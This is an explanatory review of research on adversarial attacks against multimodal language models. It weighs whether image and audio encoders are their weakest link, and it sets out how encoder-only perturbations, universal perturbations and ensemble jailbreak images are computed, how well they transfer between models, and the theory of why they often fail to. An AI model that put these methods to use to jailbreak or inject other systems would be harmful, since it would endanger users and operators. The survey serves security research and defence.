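# Are modality encoders the weakest link in multimodal model security?

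## How a multimodal model is assembled and what "weakest link" can mean

A multimodal language model accepts images or sound as well as text, and usually answers in text. Developers build most of these models by taking a network that already handles pictures or speech and a language model that already handles text, and training them to work together. Reusing existing networks saves a lot of computing, but it also puts the same few networks inside many different models, so a flaw in one network might be a flaw in every model that contains it. Since 2023, security researchers have suspected that these models are easiest to attack through the part that processes images or sound.

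In a multimodal model, a modality encoder is the network that turns an image or a sound into vectors, lists of numbers that the rest of the model can use. A connector is a small network that maps those vectors into the language model's input space. The backbone is the language model, which receives everything and writes the answer.

### From an image file to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open research model. Attack studies often use its successor, LLaVA-1.5. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street to LLaVA-1.5 and asks what it shows.

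Preprocessing code, which involves no learning, first brings the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder, a public network named CLIP, divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide. It outputs one vector for each square, 576 in all, as *Imp* (2024), a paper on multimodal models for phones, describes. The connector then converts each vector to the length of a word embedding, the vector by which the language model represents a piece of text. In the first LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix W, so that H = W·Z, where Z stands for the encoder's vectors and H for the converted ones. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper on LLaVA-1.5, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network. Finally, the software joins the 576 converted vectors to the embeddings of the user's question, and the backbone, a language model named Vicuna, generates its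 answer from the combined sequence. Vicuna receives no pixels, so if the encoder's vectors describe a bus where the photograph has a tree, nothing later in the pipeline can compare them with the photograph.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). In each batch of pairs, the training pushes the vector of each image towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. The resulting image vector has roughly the same meaning as a sentence about the image, which is why it suits a language model so well. OpenAI published the weights, the network's learned numbers, and anyone can download them.

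Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then adjusted the connector and Vicuna together. They left CLIP unchanged in both stages, so an attacker who downloads CLIP ViT-L/14, the version they used, has an exact copy of LLaVA's encoder.

### From a spoken sentence to an answer

Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the same design for sound in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*. For a ten-second spoken question, preprocessing resamples the recording to 16,000 samples per second, which makes 160,000 numbers. It then computes a mel-spectrogram, which is a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder processes the table, and a pooling layer shortens the result until each vector covers about 40 milliseconds. About 250 vectors reach the backbone,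 Qwen-7B, which answers the question without a transcript ever being made. Chu and colleagues mention no separate connector.

Qwen2-Audio's encoder started as the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022), and its weights are also public. Unlike LLaVA's developers, Chu and colleagues kept training the encoder along with the language model, so public Whisper only approximates the encoder in Qwen2-Audio. An attack computed on Whisper therefore has to work on the retrained encoder too.

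### Other ways to build such a system

Earlier voice assistants used a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes what the user said and a text-only language model reads the transcript. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Alignment Curse* that this adds delay and loses everything in a voice that words do not capture. It also limits what an attacker can send to the language model. The recogniser contains an encoder too, and noise may make it write the wrong words, but the language model receives only text, which a filter can inspect. But a cascade offers no protection against an attack that consists of words. If a typed request gets past the model's safety training, the same request read aloud will too, provided the recogniser transcribes it correctly.

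The opposite approach is to train one network on all modalities together. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts designs by how early they combine modalities. It classifies LLaVA's arrangement of encoder, connector and language model as late fusion. Mid-fusion models, in which it includes Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi K2.5, keep separate encoders but feed their outputs into a backbone trained jointly on several modalities. Early-fusion models, such as Chameleon, use a single operation to map every input into one shared space from the start. Some of these use an image tokenizer, which turns a picture into discrete symbols from a fixed vocabulary.

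The assembled design is still the usual one in late 2026. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multimodal models use a pretrained vision encoder, though Kimi K3's developers trained its encoder from scratch with the backbone, and a few models have no encoder and take in patches of pixels directly. The researchers trained all three kinds on the same data with equal total compute. The encoder trained from scratch did as well as the pretrained ones at answering questions about images. The models without an encoder did worse, even when the researchers enlarged the backbone by the encoder's parameter count. They measured accuracy and did not test attacks, but the result bears on security because it gives developers a reason to keep some dedicated vision component and, if they are training a whole model anyway, much less reason to use the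 same public encoder as everyone else.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) write the altered input as x + δ, where the size of δ must stay within a budget ε (epsilon). Under the most common measure of size, ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 lets each one move by at most four steps, which people rarely notice. But the budget applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change all 338,688 values in a LLaVA-1.5 image.

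To find δ, the attacker chooses a target output and a loss function that measures how far the model's actual output is from it. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would bring the output closer to the target. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, computes the gradient again and repeats, keeping δ within the budget.

How much of this an attacker can do depends on access:

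- With white-box access the attacker has the weights of the complete system and can compute gradients from the answer all the way back to the pixels.
- With grey-box access the attacker knows the encoder but not the backbone. There is then no answer to optimise, and the attacker works on the encoder's vectors instead, moving them towards those of some other content. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes early attack images that its authors made with nothing but the vision encoder.
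- With black-box access the attacker can submit inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a commercial service can. The usual methods are to send many queries, or to compute the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers.

Public encoders blur these levels of access. A company may keep its model secret, but if it uses CLIP as its encoder, an attacker who guesses this moves from black-box to grey-box access. Jain and colleagues add that encoders inherit weaknesses from their pretraining, so images made to fool an ordinary classifier can also fool a multimodal model's encoder. Yet only 4 of the 65 works the survey tabulates assume grey-box access, while 36 assume black-box, 16 white-box and 9 a mixture. Images or video feature in 58 of the works, and audio in just 9.

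Researchers use these labels differently. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) apply "black-box" to an attacker who has the weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of the random image transformations that the user applies at the end. By the definitions above, this is close to white-box access. A defence that works in their setting may fail against an attacker who also knows about the transformations.

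### Three things an attacker may want

An attacker's simplest goal is misperception, in which the model detects something that is not in the image or audio. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions placed in content it was only meant to read, such as a picture on a web page. In a jailbreak, the model answers a request it was trained to refuse.

These goals usually belong to different attackers. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish a malicious user, who wants a jailbreak, from a malicious third party, who plants a prompt injection for an honest user's assistant to read. The third party often has to hide the attack from the honest user, so a small budget ε is a real restriction. That limit hardly matters to a malicious user, who has nobody to hide the attack from and can submit an image of pure static. Misperception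 is also normally a third party's goal, since few people gain by deceiving their own assistant about a photograph.

Wrong vectors from the encoder may be enough to cause a misperception, because the backbone has no other information about the picture. A jailbreak also requires the backbone to write something its training discourages, and the backbone could still refuse after receiving thoroughly manipulated vectors. Attacks on the encoder alone should therefore work best for causing misperceptions, and success there is weak evidence about jailbreaks.

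### Why suspicion fell on encoders in 2023

The original argument was about continuous inputs. Text reaches a language model as tokens from a fixed list, with no token halfway between two others, so a gradient gives only a rough hint about which token to try next. But a pixel's value can change by a single step, and the gradient gives the direction. Carlini and colleagues wrote that this makes adversarial images "orders of magnitude simpler to create" than adversarial text.

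Their experiments seemed to support this. They took the two strongest automated text attacks they knew of, let each alter up to 30 tokens, and counted a success when the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. Neither attack succeeded more than about 8% of the time against Vicuna. Image attacks with white-box access succeeded on every attempt against LLaVA and two similar models, Mini GPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter.

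Carlini and colleagues took the text attacks that had failed against Vicuna and ran them on GPT-2, a small older model, using test cases in which a brute-force search had already found a working text input. The better attack solved 11% of the cases and the other 3%. Because the attacks missed solutions that existed, their failure against Vicuna was better evidence of their own weakness than of Vicuna's robustness. The researchers therefore did not conclude that text was safe, and they conjectured that better text attacks would come.

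Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, called visual input "a weak link" and compared image and text attacks on one model, MiniGPT-4. An image takes up 32 token positions in that model, and they counted about 10^362507 possible images against at most 10^128 possible texts of that length. The difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because even 10^128 texts are far too many to search and attackers rely on gradients instead. Their direct comparison of the attacks is more useful. With no limit on the perturbation, an adversarial image raised the share of toxic continuations on a standard set of prompts from 35% to 66%. An adversarial text of equal length, optimised for the same objective, reached 55% and took about twelve times the computation. Qi and colleagues cautioned that better text methods might narrow the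 gap. Zou and colleagues published such a method the same year. According to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), it used greedy search guided by gradients to automatically produce text that made aligned models misbehave.

The 2023 experiments don't show whether the encoder contributed to the attacks' success. Both groups computed gradients through the entire system, from the answer back to the pixels, so the perturbation could exploit the encoder, the connector, the backbone or all of them at once. A model without an encoder accepts the same continuous pixels, so the argument from continuity applies to it too.

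### Four tests for a weakest link

"Weakest link" compares the system to a chain. The comparison is fair for a single image, because the image passes through preprocessing, encoder, connector and backbone in turn. But an attacker can also use text instead of an image, so a part can be the most fragile stage on its own route while another route is easier to attack. Identifying the weakest link therefore requires four separate tests.

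The sufficiency test is whether an attack computed from the encoder alone succeeds, judged by the complete system's answer. A large shift in the encoder's vectors does not count if the answer stays the same. White-box attacks computed through the whole model do not count either, which excludes the main results of 2023.

The transfer test is whether the attack also works on other systems that share the part, and it needs a comparison with systems that do not. Experiments by Qi and colleagues show why. Images they optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34% to 58% in InstructBLIP, but only from 9% to 18% in a LLaVA built on a different backbone. The shared encoder family could explain the InstructBLIP result, but so could Vicuna, the language model that MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP also share.

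A part passes the repair test if fixing it alone restores security. Showing that the fix is necessary is not enough. Malik and colleagues found that training a LLaVA-type model on attacked images made it worse on both clean and attacked images when it kept an ordinary CLIP encoder. This is evidence that a robust encoder is necessary. The encoder would pass the repair test only if replacing it with a robust one, and changing nothing else, made attacks on the system fail, including attacks by someone who knows about the replacement.

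The last question is whether another route to the same goal is easier. A fair comparison holds the goal and the attacker's access fixed and measures the effort each route takes, as Qi and colleagues did with their factor of twelve. It also has to use the best known attack for each route, so the answer can change when someone improves one of those attacks. The factor of twelve applies to the text attacks available in mid-2023.

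## Attacks computed from the vision encoder alone

To pass the sufficiency test, an attack must be computed from the encoder alone and still change the complete system's answer. Several groups have built such attacks on images since 2023, mostly to cause misperception. Their results are the best support for the claim that encoders are the weakest link.

### Pushing the patch vectors away from their clean values

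*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes perturbations from only an image and a public copy of CLIP. It first runs the clean image through CLIP and keeps the vectors for its patches, the squares of CLIP's grid. It then alters the pixels, within the budget, to make the new patch vectors as dissimilar as possible from the clean ones, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The calculation involves no question, correct answer or language model, so the attacker can use the same altered image whatever the user later asks.

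Besides the patch vectors, CLIP outputs one vector that summarizes the whole image, called the class token. Several earlier attacks targeted the class token, but LLaVA passes only the patch vectors to its language model, so those attacks affect the answer only indirectly. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a budget of 4/255, attacking the class token cut the captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5, while attacking the patch vectors cut it to 7.1. Studies that attack only the class token therefore underestimate how exposed these models are.

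Mei and colleagues ran their main experiments on LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes (7 and 13 billion parameters) and OpenFlamingo-9B, all with the same CLIP encoder. They used 500 images per test, and the scores below are averages over the three models. The captioning score, CIDEr, compares a model's caption with captions that people wrote for the same photograph, and it can exceed 100.

| Test | Clean images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Drop at 4/255 |
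|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning (COCO) | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| General questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |

The percentages are drops in average score, not the share of images that fooled a model. The 75.7% is specific to TextVQA, where the model must read a sign or a label and can rarely guess. Many VQAv2 questions need only a yes or a no, so a model that saw nothing would still get a good share of them right. Mei and colleagues point to another cause, which is that the models give more attention to the user's words when answering VQAv2 questions than when writing captions. Their tables include no test with blank images, which would show how much of the remaining 36.3 comes from guessing.

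On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the encoder-only attack did most of the damage of the strongest white-box attack in the comparison, in about a fifth of the time. It lowered the captioning score to 7.1 and the TextVQA score to 10.1, while the white-box attack lowered them to 3.1 and 0.0. Full access to the model therefore still helps, especially on question answering. When Mei and colleagues extended the encoder-only attack to also disrupt the language model's internal states, it took almost four times as long and worked slightly better on one captioning dataset and slightly worse on the other.

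The encoder-only attack has an advantage when the attacker doesn't know the user's task. A white-box attack computed for VQAv2 questions left the captioning score at 58.5, because it was tailored to spoil answers to those questions. White-box attacks on captioning tended to leave part of the original scene in the caption, whereas the encoder-only attack produced captions about unrelated things, such as a game controller.

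### From a changed vector to a changed answer

Mei and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect the damage to pass through the connector. Their Proposition 1 concerns a linear connector, a single matrix W like the one in the first LLaVA. If Δ is the change in the encoder's vectors, then

size of the change after the connector ≥ σ_min(W) × size of Δ,

where size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its input along certain perpendicular directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them.

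Suppose the encoder's vectors have only two entries, and the connector doubles the first and halves the second. Its singular values are 2 and 0.5. An attack that changes a vector by (3, 4), which has size 5, changes the connector's output by (6, 2), which has size about 6.3. Of all changes of size 5, the connector shrinks (0, 5) the most, to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If the connector instead multiplied the second entry by zero, σ_min would be 0 and the change (0, 5) would disappear, so the guarantee requires a connector that discards no direction.

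LLaVA's connector turns vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096, so it can preserve every direction. Mei and colleagues report a smallest singular value of about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But LLaVA-1.5's connector has two layers with a non-linear function between them, which can map two different inputs to almost the same output, so the singular value of one matrix gives no lower bound for the whole connector. OpenFlamingo doesn't use a linear connector either. The proposition therefore applies to the original LLaVA but to none of the three models in the main experiments.

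There is good experimental evidence that these attacks also work on models with other connectors. *Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier encoder-only attack and tested it on models with different connectors, using a CLIP similarity score to measure how well each caption matched the original image. For LLaVA, which has a linear connector, the score fell from 31.9 to 20.3. BLIP-2's connector is a small transformer that condenses the patch vectors into a short fixed-length list, and its score fell from 30.4 to 20.3, so condensing the vectors did not filter out the attack.

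The argument has a larger gap after the connector. The bound holds for any change in the vectors, including a harmless one from slightly brightening a photograph, so it doesn't imply that the answer will be wrong. For example, in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) attacked the encoders of LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP on images from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The encoders' accuracy at matching the images to their captions fell below 1%, but the complete models' accuracy on the questions fell by less than 7%.

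Cui and colleagues suggest two reasons. ScienceQA questions often contain enough text to answer without the picture, and an attack aimed at the main object may leave other details intact. In one of their examples, the attack made the embedding of a photograph of two sheep less similar to that of the phrase "a photo of a sheep". LLaVA misidentified the animals but still answered questions about other parts of the scene correctly. The same kind of attack severely reduced performance on captioning, where the model has only the image to rely on.

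The language model may also rely on different parts of the image from those the encoder emphasises. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ranked each image's patches by their importance to CLIP and by their importance to LLaVA while it generated its answer. They took the top fifth of each ranking and divided the number of patches in both groups by the number in at least one. This ratio averaged 0.112, and two groups chosen at random would give about 0.111, so the patches most important to CLIP did not predict those most important to LLaVA. An attacker who concentrates on the patches the encoder emphasises may therefore disrupt ones that the answer doesn't depend on. *VEAttack* largely avoids this problem by changing all the patch vectors at once.

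### Disruption is easier than control

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's description is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack must make the model describe what the attacker chose. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested both on four open models, again using only the vision encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters. They took 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For the targeted attacks, they paired each photograph with another random one and moved the encoder's output towards its output for the second. In their illustration, Granite-Vision describes a photograph of a military tank as an ambulance.

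The table gives their success rates in per cent. Their budgets are fractions of the full pixel range. A budget of 0.05 is about 13/255, roughly three times the larger budget in *VEAttack*, and 0.20 is 51/255.

| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
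| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Phi-3.5-Vision was about as easy to disrupt as Qwen2.5-VL but almost impossible to steer. Much of the gap arises because steering requires a more specific change to the encoder's output. LLaVA-1.5's encoder, for example, outputs about 590,000 numbers for each image, grouped into vectors. An attacker can disrupt the model by moving these vectors in almost any direction, because most vectors far from the clean ones no longer describe the photograph. To steer the model, the attacker has to bring them close to the vectors of one particular picture while changing a smaller number of pixel values by only a few intensity levels each.

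Doubling the budget from 0.10 to 0.20 did not improve the attacks on Granite-Vision or Phi-3.5-Vision, so the budget isn't the only limit on control. One possible reason is that the attack weighs all the encoder's numbers equally, although the language model depends on some far more than others. Zini and colleagues also had to adapt their method to each model, since the models give access to different layers, and the adaptation may have suited Phi-3.5-Vision badly. The 2% result for Phi-3.5-Vision comes from one attack and doesn't establish that the model is robust. Better targeted methods already exist. For instance, *V-Attack* (2025) reports that its method, which changes chosen parts of an image's meaning, has an average success rate 36% above that of earlier methods.

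An attacker's control over the output can also be fragile. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes a picture of sunflowers altered so that a model described it as "a red and black bird sitting on top of a tree branch". After the researchers added some random noise, the model described the bird as sitting on a sunflower. With more noise, it described a painting of three sunflowers, so the noise removed the attack's effect while leaving the picture mostly intact.

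Whether an attacker needs disruption or control depends on the goal. Disruption is enough to make a content filter miss a banned photograph. An attacker needs control to pass off a tank as an ambulance or to plant an instruction that the model will obey. The rates above 93% are therefore poor evidence about prompt injection.

### How far to trust the success rates

Zini and colleagues used a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, as the judge. For untargeted attacks, it compared one-sentence descriptions of the original and altered images for differences in meaning. The researchers report no human check of its verdicts. If the judge found differences too often, it would raise the untargeted rates and lower the targeted ones, exaggerating the gap. It seems to have rarely matched unrelated descriptions, because it counted only 2% of targeted attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision as successful. Granite-Vision's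 rates of 41% to 47% are therefore probably real.

A model may also describe the same photograph differently on two occasions without any attack. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, which counts an attack as successful when the similarity between two answers falls below a threshold. They asked each model for two captions of the same unaltered image. At their looser threshold, 9% of the pairs from LLaVA-1.5 counted as successful attacks, as did 25% of those from Qwen2.5-VL and 35% of those from MiniGPT-4. The Granite judge's false-positive rate may be lower or higher than these, but nobody can say how far above it 93% is without measuring it.

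The other missing comparison is random noise. Zini and colleagues don't report how often random noise as large as the full budget would count as a success. They add only a trace of noise at the start of an untargeted attack, because when the altered image is identical to the original, the distance between their vectors is zero and the gradient gives no direction. Wang and colleagues did include a noise control, with people judging the answers of a model called Otter. Random noise that they call "tiny" led to wrong answers 11% of the time, averaged over captioning and two kinds of question, while their attack, at 8/255, did so 82% of the time. This makes it unlikely that noise explains the results of Zini and colleagues at a budget of 0.05. The comparison is more necessary at 0.20, where each pixel value can move by a fifth of its range.

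On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues found that an attack through the complete model ran for more than 20 minutes without success, while the encoder-only version took about 100 seconds. That gives an attacker a reason to start with the encoder. Despite the paper's title, however, they did not compare the encoder with other points of attack, so typed text or some other route might be easier still.

### One perturbation for every image

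The attacks described so far must be computed separately for each image. Kim and colleagues used universal perturbations, single patterns meant to work when added to any image, to find the weakest parts of a vision encoder. In each layer of the encoder, every image patch collects information from the others. Query and key vectors determine how much attention one patch pays to another, and value vectors carry the content. They computed separate perturbations against the queries, keys, values and attention weights in early, middle and late layers, with a budget of 16/255, then measured how often the complete model named the wrong main object.

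In LLaVA-1.5, attacking the values in the middle layers succeeded 94% of the time, while attacking the values in all layers at once succeeded only 22%. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower rate to dilution, because the attack uses some of its perturbation budget on layers that have little influence on the language model. They conclude that the weakness is concentrated in the middle-layer values, where the encoder combines local details into larger meanings.

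Their numbers support this better for LLaVA-1.5 than for the other models. In InstructBLIP, attacks on the middle-layer queries succeeded 92% of the time, against 94% for the values. In Qwen2.5-VL, attacks on the values succeeded at least 89% of the time whichever layers they targeted, and several attacks on queries and keys also passed 90%. A defender who protected only the middle-layer values would leave those models open to attack elsewhere in the encoder. Computing the final perturbation requires only the encoder, but the researchers chose which layers to attack by watching the language model's internal state. An attacker without access to the language model would have to assume that the same layers are weak in the target system.

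The universal attack also overturned the reassuring result on ScienceQA, at least for LLaVA-1.5. A universal version of the attack by Cui and colleagues, with the same budget, reduced that model's score from 73.4% to 69.4%, while the attack on middle-layer values reduced it to 0.7%. That is far worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions, so the attack did more than deprive the model of information from the picture. Kim and colleagues note that the model often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases. Vectors from a disrupted encoder can evidently stop the language model from answering at all, even when the question contains useful text. Qwen2.5-VL's score fell much less, from 76.0% to 66.3%.

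Ordinary image handling can weaken these perturbations. When Kim and colleagues saved the attacked images as high-quality JPEG files, the attack's success rate on captioning fell from 95% to 49% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 99% to 94% for Qwen2.5-VL. A determined attacker would recompute the attack to withstand compression, which they did not do.

### Sharing an encoder means sharing the weakness

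The transfer test needs models that share an encoder but differ elsewhere. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use the EVA-CLIP encoder, and Kim and colleagues ran them with different language models, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA2-7B respectively. One perturbation computed on EVA-CLIP disrupted 97% of InstructBLIP's captions and 93% of MiniGPT-4's at the stricter threshold, compared with 2% and 14% for unaltered images. The pair is not a perfect test, because Vicuna is derived from LLaMA and the two systems have similar connectors.

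Cui and colleagues had earlier attacked EVA-CLIP and measured how often a model's caption led back to the right image description. The rate fell from 38% to 2% in InstructBLIP. Changing the language model gave almost no protection, since the rate also fell from 32% to 1% in a version of BLIP-2 built on Flan-T5, a language model unrelated to Vicuna.

Changing the encoder gave a great deal. When Mei and colleagues computed their attack on CLIP and tried it on models with other encoders, at a budget of 16/255, Qwen-VL's captioning score fell only from 138.5 to 131.2 and mPLUG-Owl2's from 132.3 to 124.9. MiniGPT-4 lost much more, from 96.7 to 55.2. Attacks computed on Qwen-VL's encoder ruined Qwen-VL's own captions and had no visible effect on LLaVA-1.5. Qwen-VL's encoder began as a larger version of CLIP, so a common origin was not enough for the attack to carry over. (Attacks computed on encoders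 trained to resist perturbations transferred better.)

These attacks work best when the attacker has the model's exact encoder, but they also work to some extent against encoders the attacker has never seen. When Zhang and colleagues computed the attack by Wang and colleagues on CLIP at 8/255, it spoiled 46% of LLaVA's captions and 31% to 32% of those from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which have their own encoders. They raised these rates to 55% for LLaVA and about 40% for the other two by concentrating the changes on the regions that a caption mentions. Combining several public encoders makes such attacks even stronger, including against commercial models.

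## Why jailbreak images did not carry over between forty open models

Encoder-only attacks make models misperceive their input, and a single perturbation can disrupt several models that share an encoder. If jailbreaks worked the same way, an image that jailbreaks one model built on CLIP should also jailbreak others built on CLIP. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* and found that this almost never happened. This is the main evidence against the idea that a flaw in a shared encoder affects every model that contains it.

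### One image, many models

Schaeffer and colleagues mostly used Prismatic, a public suite of models with the same general design as LLaVA, and added 18 models of their own. Each model's encoder was CLIP, a similar network called SigLIP, or SigLIP combined with another network, DINOv2. The backbones included Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, and only some had safety training.

For each attack, the researchers used white-box access to the attacked model to compute one image meant to make it answer many harmful requests, then showed that image to other models. Claude 3 Opus graded whether the answers were both harmful and useful to the person asking, so a model that produced nonsense instead of refusing got a low score. The scores below are these grades as percentages.

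The researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the backbone had safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, including those with the same encoder or backbone.

Earlier attacks on image classifiers transferred better when attackers computed them against several models at once. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests not used in the optimisation, but failed on every model outside the group. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many optimisation steps as jailbreaking one.

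They suggest that jailbreak images don't transfer because there are so many possible images. By their rough count, a 20-token text attack has at most 10^100 possible forms, while an image of the size they used has about 10^2,000,000. It may therefore be easy to find an image that works on eight particular models and no others. If so, attacking still more models would do little to improve transfer, and restricting what the image can look like might do more.

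### Close relatives of the attacked model

The researchers then tested transfer where it should be easier, between four models with the same CLIP encoder, Vicuna backbone and initial connector. The first was trained on LLaVA-1.5's data, and the other three on that data plus one or two more datasets. An image made for the first model raised the harmfulness scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the first model.

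More training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data worked less well on each later version. After three passes, the model scored about 40% with the image, not far above its score of about 30% without an attack.

The most informative failure was between two Prismatic models that started from identical parts but were trained differently. One went through both of LLaVA's training stages, while the other skipped the first, which trains only the connector. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a jailbreak image made for the one-stage model did not work on the two-stage model.

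Neither procedure changes the encoder, so CLIP produced identical vectors for the jailbreak image in both models. The cause of the attack's failure must therefore be in the connector or the backbone. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the connector, because the extra stage effectively makes joint training start from a different connector.

This makes it unlikely that the jailbreaks exploited a flaw in CLIP that would work on any language model attached to it. But the researchers computed their attacks through the complete model, so their search did not specifically target such a flaw. They did not try an attack designed around CLIP's vectors, which might transfer better between CLIP-based models.

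Jailbreak images did transfer strongly when they were made by attacking many near-copies of the target. In a test with nine closely related models, an image made by attacking eight of them together brought the ninth close to the maximum score, unless the ninth was the two-stage model, which again resisted. An attacker will rarely have eight near-copies of a company's private model. A company that lightly fine-tunes a public model is more exposed, since attackers can download the original and make their own variants.

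Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible. Niu and colleagues reported such attacks earlier in 2024. However, they counted any answer that did not begin with a stock refusal as a success, and they did not report how often the models complied without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of Niu's showcase requests with no image, it wrote almost the same harmful answer. They also found that random sampling alone moved scores by about ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences between attacks mean little.

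### Shared inputs and private representations

Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, and adversarial images often transfer between classifiers. But jailbreak images failed to transfer in Schaeffer's experiments and in a study of Chameleon, which has no separate encoder. To explain this, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input that all the models receive, from representation-space attacks, which change the vectors inside one model. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer, but that representation-space attacks do so only if the models' internal vectors line up geometrically.

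Their mathematical example has two models that always give the same output. Model A computes

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is a vector of H numbers that represents the input x, and w is a vector of weights that turns it into an output. Model B uses different internal coordinates. For some invertible matrix Q, it represents x as Q⁻¹φ(x) and uses the weights Qᵀw. Its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x),

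which is the same as A's for every input.

If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, the attack has the same effect on both models because they agree on every input. If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal vector, A's output changes by w · δ, while B's changes by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). These changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which an arbitrary Q will not satisfy.

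For example, suppose model A represents an input as (2, 5) and outputs the first number, while model B represents it as (5, 2) and outputs the second. Both output 2. Adding (1, 0) to each model's internal vector raises A's output to 3, but B's vector becomes (6, 2) and its output is still 2. If the attacker instead alters the input so that A's vector becomes (3, 5), B's becomes (5, 3), and both models output 3.

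Gupta and colleagues also calculate how much of a representation-space attack survives if Q is a random rotation or reflection. For a given size, the strongest attack on A points in the same direction as w. The transfer ratio R, which is the effect on B divided by the effect on A, is then

R = w · (Qw) / |w|²,

the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw points in a random direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/H, and the typical size of R is about 1/√H. More precisely, for large H the average absolute value is

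E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH)).

With H = 4,096, the length of the vectors that enter LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model, the formula gives √(2 / 12,868), or about 0.0125. On average, B's output changes by only 1.25% as much as A's, and half the time it moves in the opposite direction from what the attacker wants. Gupta and colleagues also prove that the probability of |R| reaching t is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For t = 0.1, the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over is below three in a billion.

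The example shows that two models can behave identically and yet be almost immune to each other's representation-space attacks. Its figures do not predict results for real systems. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, real networks can differ by more than a random rotation, and related models may differ by much less.

### From classifiers to multimodal models

The researchers first tested the idea on ten small image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. Perturbations added to the pixels worked almost as well on other classifiers as on the ones they were made for, but perturbations added to the vectors inside the networks rarely transferred. The exceptions were mostly at the first internal layer, where the networks probably had the least opportunity to diverge.

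The test on language models used soft prompts, sequences of optimised vectors placed directly in the model's input instead of words. Across eight independently developed models, soft prompts made for one model mostly failed on others whose vectors had the same length. But even on the model they were made for, their success varied widely between random seeds, so this test is weaker than the one on classifiers.

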